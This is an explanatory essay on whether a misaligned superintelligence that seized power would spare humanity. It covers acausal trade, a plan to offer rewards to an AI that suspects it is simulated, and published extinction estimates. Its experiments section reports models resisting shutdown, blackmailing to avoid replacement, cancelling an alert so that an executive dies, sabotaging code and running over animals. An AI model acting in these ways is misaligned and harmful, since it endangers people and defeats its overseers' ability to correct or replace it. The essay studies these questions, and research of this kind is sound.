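Under Greenblatt's definition, an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them a slight share of its resources, but it is uncertain whether an AI would care in that way. His critic thinks an advanced mind probably wouldn't. People often give to a cause without much regard to how much good the money could do elsewhere, and the critic argues that a superintelligence with the same habit would be worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt finds it plausible that a superintelligence would have some preferences that do not grow in proportion to its resources. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the first powerful AIs might have messy principles learned from human culture, and would build them into the more single-minded systems that came later.

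A fixed share might also have to be divided among many claimants. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined begging the hundredth in a line of AI models to spare Earth. The model answered that if it gave humans an Earth, all the earlier models would want one too. If the AI set aside a billionth of its resources for all such requests and divided it equally among 100 claimants, humanity would get 0.2 of the 20 galaxies, enough for a delay of a few weeks but not a year.

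### Aliens met later

An AI with no kindness at all might still spare people if somebody gave it something in return. Humanity could not make this trade itself, because the AI could take whatever people had to offer. People also could not rely on a promise the AI made before the takeover because, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The offer would have to come from someone powerful, or at least beyond the AI's reach.

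An AI might preserve humans so that it could sell them to aliens. It would scan people's brains before its industry killed them, or freeze their bodies, and carry the scans or bodies with it as it expanded. If it met another civilisation that wanted humans to live again, it could sell them for material or energy. The AI would need only one interested buyer, even if the average alien had no interest in humanity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared this to inheriting a work of art and paying a dollar a year to store it in case a collector turned up.

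Soares finds such a sale plausible, and Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility too. Neither thinks it much weakens the warning that everyone would die. Most people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, even if aliens revived a copy of them a billion years later.

The expected return from trade also favours keeping records of people over keeping them alive. Suppose the AI puts the chance of finding a buyer at 1%. If scanning everyone caused a delay that lost it 0.02 galaxies, it would break even with an expected payment of two galaxies from the buyer. Keeping Earth intact for a year might lose it three galaxies, which would require a payment of 300. The AI would therefore prefer to keep people alive only if aliens valued continuous human life far more than revived copies.

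### Acausal trade

The payer might be somewhere the AI can never go. Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate and can only predict each other. One version uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which history constantly divides into branches. It works like this:

1. In some branches, humans build a superintelligence that does what they want, and they come to control the cosmic endowment.
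2. Some of those humans would like people in less fortunate branches to live. They have billions of galaxies and could give up a few without much regret.
3. They work out what kind of AI might have taken over elsewhere, what it wants, and whether it would spare people in exchange for payment.
4. If they predict that it would, they make some of what it wants in their own branch.
5. The AI, in its branch, predicts that they will do this only if it is the sort of AI that spares people. So it spares them.

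The AI never receives anything, so the trade appeals to it only if it cares about what exists in places it cannot see or reach. The trade would appeal to an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible anywhere in reality, but not to one that wanted only to protect its own computers.

In a 2022 essay, Soares argues against the hope that an AI's theory of rational choice would make it generous. He accepts that superintelligences could bargain by predicting each other's choices, but argues that they would do so only when it gets them more of what they want. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A clever agent may cooperate with a partner who can predict its choice and will return it. The same agent would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever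 the agent chooses. By this argument, humans who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them are like the rock, so the AI gains nothing by repaying them.

Unlike rocks, humans in a more successful branch could make their payment depend on what the AI would do, but Soares has other doubts about them. They would have to guess whether the AI that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something else. They could also use the same galaxies to create happy lives in their own branch, without giving a share to a hostile AI. He allows that survivors might pay enough to get humans "an asteroid in lots of places", though he thinks it looks doubtful. Greenblatt points out that much of Soares's essay is about whether an AI would hand over half the universe, a vastly larger request than letting people live.

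Christiano mentions a related idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, many minds may reason in nearly the same way. If an AI decides to take others' values into account, it can treat that decision as evidence that similar minds elsewhere are deciding the same, which would benefit it. If many evolved civilisations care about the survival of creatures like humans, the AI would have some reason to protect humans even without agreeing to a particular bargain. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

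### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turns acausal trade into a more concrete plan. He traces the basic idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Suppose again that humans somewhere build a superintelligence that does what they want. They use a small part of their resources to run many detailed simulations of societies that are about to create advanced AI, and wait for a misaligned AI to take over in each.

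The simulated AI passes the test if it leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years and prevents them from destroying themselves. It must also change its own code so that neither it nor its successors can reverse this commitment, and do so before it is intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe. If it fails, it gets at most a computer to run on.

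A misaligned AI that takes over the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to that. By sparing Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. On average it gains if

10p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Even the proportional AI, which would kill everyone despite liking people a little, should accept this offer. It doesn't have to care about humans at all.

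If sparing Earth delayed an AI's expansion, the AI would lose much more than one planet. Matolcsi accepts this and says that the reward for sparing Earth should rise to match. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million, even if alien civilisations are also expanding into the territory it wants. He thinks enough people would want to protect their families that humanity could set aside one part in ten million for the reward.

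Whether that would be enough depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Let q be the chance of success, N the number of simulations each successful civilisation runs, G the reward in each, and C the cost of sparing real humans. An AI that weighs all these possibilities should spare people if

q × N × G > (1 − q) × C

With a 1% chance of success and a cost of three galaxies, the successful civilisation would have to offer about 300 galaxies in total, or 1.5 parts in 100 million of the 20 billion it could reach. Running more simulations with smaller rewards would not change the total. If the chance of success were below about one in 7 billion, even offering every reachable galaxy would not be enough.

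Soares suspects that the chance could be far lower than that, at least from humanity's present position. He thinks the outcome may already be almost settled, so that only extraordinary luck would change it. If success required 75 quantum events to go humanity's way, each with even odds, it would happen in about one branch in 40 billion trillion. Even with everything they owned, the survivors could not buy a single star for humans in the branches that failed. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that the simulators could come from a branch that separated 200 years ago, rather than today, and then handled AI better.

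Soares had also argued that an AI would recognise that it was in the real world and not a simulation. It could set itself problems that take enormous computing power to solve, or look for a history that explained its own existence. This is a good objection to a simulation built with today's computers, but Matolcsi's simulators control galaxies and can tamper with the AI's senses and even its reasoning. His AI also has to commit itself before it can run serious tests. Soares objects to threats as well, because a sensible AI would refuse to reward anyone who threatened it. Matolcsi also rejects threats, partly on moral grounds, and instead proposes offering the AI a bonus for cooperating.

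The simulation plan also avoids having to guess what an AI wants, because the simulators can study the AI itself. An AI that wants only to survive might hand the world back to humans in return for a guarantee of safety, although Matolcsi is unsure. An AI with cruel goals would be harder to reward, since Matolcsi would not give it ten planets to pursue them on.

Matolcsi does not present the plan as a reliable defence. An AI might not take the possibility of a simulation seriously, regardless of the calculations. It might also kill millions of people during the takeover, because a better chance of winning the real universe would be worth more to it than a few planets deducted from its reward. The plan also needs people who are willing to give up planets. Anyone who values every extra planet equally would consider it a bad trade, since it gives up several planets for each one saved. Matolcsi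 answers that some people would give up part of their own share, and he intends to be one of them.

### When other bidders want something else

If an AI would change how it treats people in return for a reward, others besides humans and friendly aliens might offer it one. Soares asks why simulators should reward an AI for being nice to people rather than for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a civilisation like ours would have an unusually strong reason to simulate this moment in history, so an AI should think of them first. He accepts that the AI might find so many other possible simulators that it would give up trying to please any of them.

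Some bidders might want humans kept alive in conditions that humans would hate. A curious civilisation could prefer a few untouched specimens in storage, or a well-kept zoo. Others might want to make people suffer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected to people discussing AIs keeping humans alive without mentioning fates worse than death, and found this omission more troubling than Yudkowsky's failure to answer Christiano.

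Greenblatt would find it rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that ordinary people considered about as bad as death, because beings who care enough about humans to pay for them seem likely to care what humans want. His critic in that discussion was less sure, because an AI would have to decide what to do with people long before it knew who the bidders were. Scanning people would leave it the most options. It could sell the scans to a collector, or use them to rebuild human society for a buyer who wanted people to be free. A living population on Earth would mainly interest buyers who already cared about its freedom.

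## Observation and experiment: how the strong treat the weak, and what AI models prefer

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so evidence about whether one would show slight kindness has to come from other minds. Humans have held power over weaker beings for thousands of years, and researchers can now test how AI models behave when sparing someone means giving something up. Neither is a close comparison, because evolution shaped human motives by a very different process from AI training, and today's models have far less power than a superintelligence would.

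### How people treat weaker beings

World economic output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so Christiano is right that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. Governments, charities and companies spend something over $100 billion a year on conserving nature, or about a thousandth of world output. Much of that money protects things people use, such as clean water and tourist attractions. But even if only one dollar in a thousand went to wild species for their own sake, that would be a millionth of world output. An AI that gave up a thousandth of that share, or one part in a billion of its resources, could delay its expansion by several years.

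Farming is less encouraging. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, and keep many of them in crowded sheds. Most meat-eaters would probably say they care about animals, but they care more about cheap meat. Meat is a substantial benefit, though, and an AI that spared humanity would give up far less. Factory farming is therefore good evidence that a moderate gain outweighs weak kindness, but much weaker evidence that a gain of one part in a billion would. It also shows that survival doesn't guarantee a tolerable life.

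In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares uses horses to show what can happen to animals that people stop needing. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors replaced them. Soares thinks the number of cows might also collapse once laboratories can grow meat. He accepts that many horses are still alive because some people enjoy having them around, and says that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them.

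Horses were never in danger of extinction, but their population fell by almost nine-tenths, partly because owners bred fewer foals. An AI could reduce the human population that gently only if it was willing to wait decades.

Other species have died out without anyone wanting them to. The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, had legal protection, and scientists tried to save it. Fishing gear, ship traffic and dams still ruined its habitat, and a search of the river in 2006 found none. Millions of people used the Yangtze, and none of them could decide alone whether the dolphin would live. Humans might meet a similar fate if several AIs were racing each other, whereas a single AI in full control could choose to slow down.

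Conquered peoples could plead and bargain with their conquerors, as humans could with an AI. After 1492, the population of the Americas fell by perhaps 80% or 90% in a century and a half. Diseases that Europeans brought were the main cause, but war, forced labour and hunger also killed many people. The conquerors had the same human nature as their victims, and most professed a religion that taught love of strangers. Tens of millions of Indigenous people live in the Americas today, so this history fits a forecast of enormous loss of life without extinction.

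The conquerors' incentives differed from an AI's in two ways. They needed workers for mines and fields, which gave them a selfish reason to keep people alive that an AI with robots would not have. But they also wanted the land their victims lived on, and leaving it alone would have meant giving up most of what they hoped to gain, whereas an AI would give up only about a billionth by leaving humans theirs.

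### Whether coups are a fair model

Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and he thinks this carries over to AI to some extent. People who seize a government usually do best by taking over its institutions quickly and giving everyone else little reason to fight. Thailand's army, for example, took power in 2006 with almost no violence.

Several readers of Greenblatt's notes objected that coup leaders want a population to rule. Killing the public would destroy much of what they were trying to gain, but an AI would not need subjects. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off oil or minerals also need few of their citizens, yet their coups are not especially murderous. Another reader answered that such rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that other countries may impose sanctions on a regime that massacres people. An AI that had defeated every government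 would not depend on foreign customers.

Greenblatt's better argument is that mass killing early in a takeover could provoke a strong response, while an AI that kept gaining influence peacefully might never need to kill. This argument does not depend on a need for subjects, which does not always restrain people anyway. When Indonesia's army rose to power in 1965 and 1966, soldiers and militias killed around half a million people, and perhaps many more. Greenblatt's argument is a reason to expect fewer deaths during a takeover, but it is little help in predicting how an AI would treat people once they could no longer resist.

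### When an AI's survival conflicts with what people want

Tests from November 2026 show that AI models fairly often protect themselves against the wishes of the people they work for. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simulated tools, and a simulated person asked each to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or report its own fault. The models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. This included protests and delays as well as sabotage, but in 70% of these cases the person never got the outcome they needed. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

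Some of this resistance looked more like concern for people. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but it resisted in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

Unlike the results above, *ConflictBench* (2026) includes a test that directly compares a human life with an AI's survival. After an AI chooses to destroy itself to save people, it faces three rounds of pressure to change its mind, including claims that the people are ungrateful. The instructions for writing this pressure include the remark that "current pass rates are too high", which suggests that models often stuck with the sacrifice in earlier versions of the test.

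An experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 had a much more disturbing result. In a simulated company, an executive was about to replace the AI and had aims that conflicted with its goal. The executive then became trapped in a server room, and the AI could cancel the emergency alert that would bring help. Fortune (2025) reported that when models faced both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, a majority acted in ways that led to the executive's death. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models this way.

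A related test gives some evidence that the models were not just playing along with a story. In that test, models could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Zhang and colleagues cite its results for Claude Opus 4, which used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

Anthropic has since changed its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the earlier failures. The new training material explains the principles behind good conduct and includes stories about AIs that behave admirably under stress. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on the company's tests for this kind of misconduct.

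Success on those tests has not carried over to every situation. The later Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61% of its runs in *SurvAIval*, although it often just handed the decision back to the person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### What models will pay to spare an animal

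An animal can offer a model nothing in return for being spared. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel from a supply of 208. Each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything.

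The researchers ran the game with two sets of instructions. One said that the drivers' score included their morality, without defining what counted as moral. The other mentioned only crops and teamwork. These are the shares of encounters in which four of the models drove over the animal:

| Model | Morality in the instructions | No mention of morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
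| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

About a fifth of detours needed no extra fuel, so models that drove over every animal presumably killed some that they could have avoided this way. DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals in the game, then reasoned that "there's no downside to driving over the pig".

These results count against the view that AI systems are slightly kind by default. Even the kindness that the moral instruction produced was fragile. Adding four lines to the instructions about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from about 4% to 39%. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because they treated the farm animals as valuable property. People living under an AI that had no use for them would be more like the wild animals.

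On the other hand, the animals existed only as text in a game, and the second set of instructions rewarded only the harvest and teamwork. Most of the models also had an idea of morality that covered animals, and a brief reminder was enough to make them act on it. The experiment can't show whether a superintelligence that no longer took instructions would act on such an idea without a reminder.

### How models value human lives

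Researchers also ask models which outcomes they prefer, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five question formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as shutdown and loss of memory. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, leaving 12.4% that would carry over to a different format.

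Models' judgements about human lives also shift with context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while doing tasks such as writing a news article or a school essay. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, but the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

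Trhlik and colleagues were retesting a method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. Because a model may answer differently each time, the method gives every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

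where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two averages are the same. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these values to the models' choices and used them to work out how many lives of one kind a model treated as equal to another.

OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, which is encouraging, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

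One detail bears directly on how an AI might share out its resources. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's value for N units of a good, such as lives saved, often fits the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

so each further unit adds less than the one before. If an AI kept such values after a takeover and simply added them together, it would behave like the fixed-share AI described earlier, which reserves part of its resources for each concern however rich it becomes. That would favour human survival. But the models were judging lives and other familiar goods, so the curve may not hold for galaxies.

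It is also unclear whether these preferences motivate models to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models made consistent choices. They then told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a certain country. Judges favoured the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is close to chance. The rate was 76.8% when a model was simply urged to do well. GPT-4o's apparent selfishness may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do with power, as may any apparent concern for human life.

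### Human-like or alien motives

Even a perfect measurement of what today's models prefer would leave much uncertainty about what a superintelligence would do. Current models work under instructions, and developers can retrain them when they misbehave. Neither constraint would apply to a superintelligence that had taken over. It could also reflect at length on conflicts among its aims and decide which ones to keep, and its idea of kindness might change as it did so, as Habryka expects.

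*HarvestBench* offers limited evidence about the effects of reflection. When its instructions mentioned morality, reasoning before acting reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's kill rate from 94.3% to 4.5%. Without the moral instruction, reasoning reduced the rate only from 100% to 98.4%. Reasoning helped the model apply a value mentioned in its instructions, but almost never led it to spare an animal unprompted.

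Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have alien motives. In their view, training rewards certain behaviour and leaves an AI with whatever mix of drives happened to produce that behaviour. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but did not make people want that above all else. An AI with such drives would probably most want a world that humans considered almost worthless.

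The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply to their book shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks the comparison with evolution misses an important difference. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make it their goal. AI models learn from human writing and acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training. A model can understand a concept without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape what the AI wants.

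He also points out that when models misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. He argues that people who treat strange behaviour as evidence of alien motives should also count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI motives will be quite alien. He finds some of the AI models' written reasoning published by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, "creepy". His main hope is that an AI with strange motives could still follow instructions and refuse to seize power. That hope is less reassuring about life after a takeover, because the AI would already have failed to refuse. Its earlier good behaviour would also be weaker evidence of kindness, since it might have been hiding what it wanted.

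Human-like motives would not guarantee that an AI would treat humans well either. An AI that learned its values from human writing could pick up the attitudes of people who protect whales or those of people who keep chickens in crowded sheds.

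## Published probabilities and surveys: whether humans would survive a takeover

Several researchers have given probabilities for what an AI would do with people after a takeover, although the evidence about its motives is too thin to settle the question. Greenblatt's estimate, in Redwood Research's notes, is the most detailed. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies, and the expected death toll is about half of the people now alive. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and skips some steps, but he gives enough numbers for a reader to check most of the reasoning.

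### Deaths from industrial growth

More than half of Greenblatt's extinction risk comes from AI industry that makes Earth unlivable. He reaches his figure for it like this:

1. An AI probably has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because someone would compensate it. He puts this at 85%.
2. A small motive fails to protect people about 20% of the time. The chance that a motive exists and works is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
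3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that it carries more than a thousandth of the weight in the AI's decisions. A large motive would probably overcome whatever defeats a small one, so he lowers the failure rate to 15%. The chance of protection becomes 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.
4. That leaves 28%. Some AIs might not want fast industrial growth, so he settles on a 25% chance that a high fraction of people die.
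5. He puts the chance that everyone dies in this way at 15%.

An AI with a slight preference for saving people can still fail to do so because it is impatient or racing rivals. It might also never get round to it, since human organisations are bad at tasks that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and an AI could be too. Greenblatt considers such neglect unlikely, partly because an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle these tasks better than people do.

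The reduction in step 3 is reasonable. If a large motive always worked, only the 55% of cases with a small motive could fail. A fifth of those is 11% of all cases, or about 13% of the cases with a motive. Greenblatt's 15% is slightly higher, which allows for large motives sometimes failing too.

He doesn't explain step 5. His numbers are consistent with everyone dying if the AI has no motive to spare them (15%), and some people surviving if it has a motive that proves too weak. But it isn't obvious why a weak motive would save anyone if several AIs were racing each other and none could risk slowing down. Someone who doubts that anyone would survive in that case might put the probability of extinction from industry closer to 25%.

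Greenblatt expects industrial growth to kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that. Cases where a large share of people die, but not all, account for another 7, which implies about 70% of people die in those cases. Milder cases account for the remaining 7 or so.

### Deaths during the takeover

People could also die while an AI was still trying to gain or keep power. Greenblatt guesses that if industry does not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone. In Redwood Research's notes, the death toll could be anywhere from almost no one to a majority of the population.

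Human survival depends heavily on how strong the AI is. A weaker AI would find it harder to be sure of victory without killing people, and if it gained only partial control, it might kill most of humanity to protect its position. Earlier AIs might also try to take over and fail, with many deaths each time. Having many rogue AIs in different situations would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from starting a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while and would lose them if it began killing people.

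Denkenberger worries that a power-seeking AI might attempt a takeover despite poor odds instead of waiting, because developers usually retire a model fairly soon. He thinks such an attempt would have to rely on violence or the threat of it, whereas an AI that had escaped its developers could wait.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that by far the most plausible route to extinction is an AI killing people to secure its takeover. The commenter argues that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, it could remove all these threats with an engineered virus. The commenter thinks people would be safe from this only if a single AI became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which Greenblatt seems to consider unlikely.

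Greenblatt repeats that an AI could gain control peacefully, and also asks how much killing 90% of people instead of 30% would improve its chances. If the improvement is very small, even a ruthless AI might stop well short of extinction. This reply is fair if the AI can hide its intentions, but weaker if people have already discovered it and are trying to shut it down.

Another commenter suggested that an AI could trick countries into a nuclear war and rebuild with whatever robots and factories remained. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of people, with fewer than a billion dying in the initial exchange. The commenter then accepted that their view of nuclear winter was probably out of date. By Greenblatt's figures, more than six billion people would survive such a war, though it could be the worst disaster in history.

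### Deaths that an AI wants, and the total

Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that AIs actively want something that kills many people, including a 4% chance that it kills everyone. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might develop strong preferences about what humans should be like and remake them to match. He thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would usually lose interest in the particular people alive at the time. An AI might also harm people to threaten another power that cared about them, and Greenblatt thinks this would probably be worse for them than death.

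Adding the three chances of extinction gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24%. This slightly overstates the total, because the causes can overlap. If they are independent, the total is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

and Greenblatt's "around 25%" is a fair rounding of either figure.

For the number of deaths, he estimates that about 35% of people die in the cases where humanity survives. The average over all cases is then

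0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%

Redwood Research does not show how it reached the 35%, but its other figures roughly reproduce it. They imply that, if humanity survives, industry kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21% and hostile wishes perhaps 3%. If those risks are independent, the combined figure is 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), or about 36%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is still unclear whether the inputs are right. Greenblatt thinks the outcome could be anything from very few deaths to extinction. Averaged over that range, any one person has about even odds of surviving, but this is not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

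### The number that matters most

The 85% in step 1 affects the result more than any other input. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the outline of the argument but could not put the chance that an AI would care even slightly above 10% to 15%. This reader gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. If the 85% is replaced with 10% to 15%, and small motives still work 80% of the time, the chance that industrial growth kills most people rises from about 25% to about 90%.

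The reader's main argument is that a takeover is evidence against the AI having good motives. An AI would care about people in a lasting and recognisable way only if its developers had succeeded at a very difficult task, and if they had, there would probably have been no takeover. Greenblatt answered a similar objection by saying that a small preference for respecting what existing beings want is reasonably likely to appear by default, since humans have one although nobody designed them to. The objector thought this was too much to conclude from one species.

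Greenblatt has since become a little less optimistic. In a later comment, he put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself to give up one ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%. At Ord's rate, that share equals about six months' delay, which is enough to move people into shelters but perhaps not to keep Earth intact. He put the chance that trade would provide a sufficient reason at 75%, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered it more to do something else.

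If the two reasons were independent and the condition always held, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84%

which is almost exactly the original 85%. But if the condition held only two times in three, the total would fall to about 68%. Greenblatt also agrees that the two reasons are linked, since evidence that kindness is rare would count against both, and this would lower the total further.

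In the same comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity, or does something equally bad to them, from about 25% to 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. His total estimate for extinction would rise from about 25% to about 32% if he meant extinction from industry alone, but would not change if he meant extinction from all causes.

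### Other estimates

Greenblatt had given higher figures in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it would kill everyone in that case at two-thirds, which makes the chance that a takeover would kill everyone about 33%. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do. His estimate of near-total death has moved from 50% to 20% and then back up somewhat, and no new experiment explains the changes.

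In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that killed most humans, so he expected most people to die in about half of takeovers. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrived, such as a more destructive war. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

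The 22% estimate is now out of date. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A higher chance of takeover does not by itself change the share of takeovers that people would survive.

Christiano and Greenblatt both arrive at about half, but they disagree about why people would die. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause. He also ranks killings by weak AIs during a takeover, and AIs with unusual aims or little patience, above an indifferent AI that kills people for their resources. Greenblatt gives indifference much more weight. An AI with no motive to spare people accounts for 15 of the 28 percentage points in step 4. The disagreement matters because agreements among AIs could prevent many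 deaths if war between AIs is the main danger, but would not make an indifferent AI spare anyone.

Others have given similar figures. Shulman said he agreed with Christiano's assessment "approximately in full". A commenter on Christiano's 2023 guesses thought that many humans would go on to live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers, but suspected that the similarity between the two sets of numbers mostly showed how little information such guesses contain. That seems right, because these people read and answer one another, and 50% is a natural answer when the arguments on both sides seem strong.

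Soares gives no percentage, but in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* he says that every plausible future he sees for humanity passes through something he would call death. He thinks an AI is unlikely to simply confine people to the Solar System with primitive technology. But he does not claim high confidence that humans would get nothing, and he mentions an alien zoo or a computer built from a spare asteroid as possibilities.

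| Estimate | Outcome if AI takes over | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, first figures | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
| Greenblatt, first figures | Everyone dies | 33% |
| Greenblatt, edited figures | More than half of people die | 40% |
| Greenblatt, edited figures | More than 99% of people die | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die | About 50% |
| Commenter on Christiano's figures | Many people live reasonable lives | About 50% |
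| Redwood Research, 2025 | Everyone dies | About 25% |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | A given person dies | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, later comment | Industry kills more than half of people | About 35% |
| Reader who doubts slight caring | Industry kills most people | About 90%, by Greenblatt's method |
| Soares | People survive without anything he would call death | Unlikely, no figure |

Some published figures give the chance of extinction but not the chance of takeover. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the estimate covers the next ten years. If AI would cause extinction only through a takeover, a 10% risk of extinction would imply a 40%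 risk of takeover if a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, but only an 11% risk if nine in ten did.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combined with Greenblatt's estimates, that implies about a 9% chance that a takeover will cause human extinction and about an 18% chance that one will kill any particular person.

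### What counts as survival

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as death. For example, an AI might scan everyone's brain without permission, let their bodies die, and run the copies in a pleasant simulated world. Redwood Research counts this as death only if those people would still object after thinking it over. Soares would probably call it death either way, since he uses the word for any future in which the AI destroys people's bodies.

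An invented example shows how much the definition of survival can matter. Suppose that after a takeover there is a 40% chance that people live on in their own bodies, on Earth or in shelters. There is a 20% chance that the AI runs copies of everyone and the copies come to accept it, a 10% chance that it stores the scans and never runs them, and a 30% chance that everyone dies and leaves no record. Someone who requires a living body would put extinction at 60%. By Greenblatt's standard it would be 40%, because he counts copies as alive if they come to accept their situation, but counts stored scans as dead. Someone who counts stored scans as survival would put it at 30%.

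Greenblatt does not think his own numbers depend much on whether unwanted copying counts as death. Keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than copying them, and he expects an AI that bothered to save people to be trying to give them what they want. He also thinks running copies takes so few resources that an AI with any reason to do it would do it. One commenter disagreed, expecting that an AI would rather scan people than keep them physically alive. If so, the forecast depends heavily on that question.

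Consent is also hard to judge when an AI controls every option. It could offer people a choice between a bare life in a shelter and life as software with a thousand times the standard of living. Most people might choose to become software, but the commenter doubted that many people today would be satisfied with a choice made under those conditions. Another reader pointed out that many religious people would prefer an ordinary death to living as a copy that aliens could buy.

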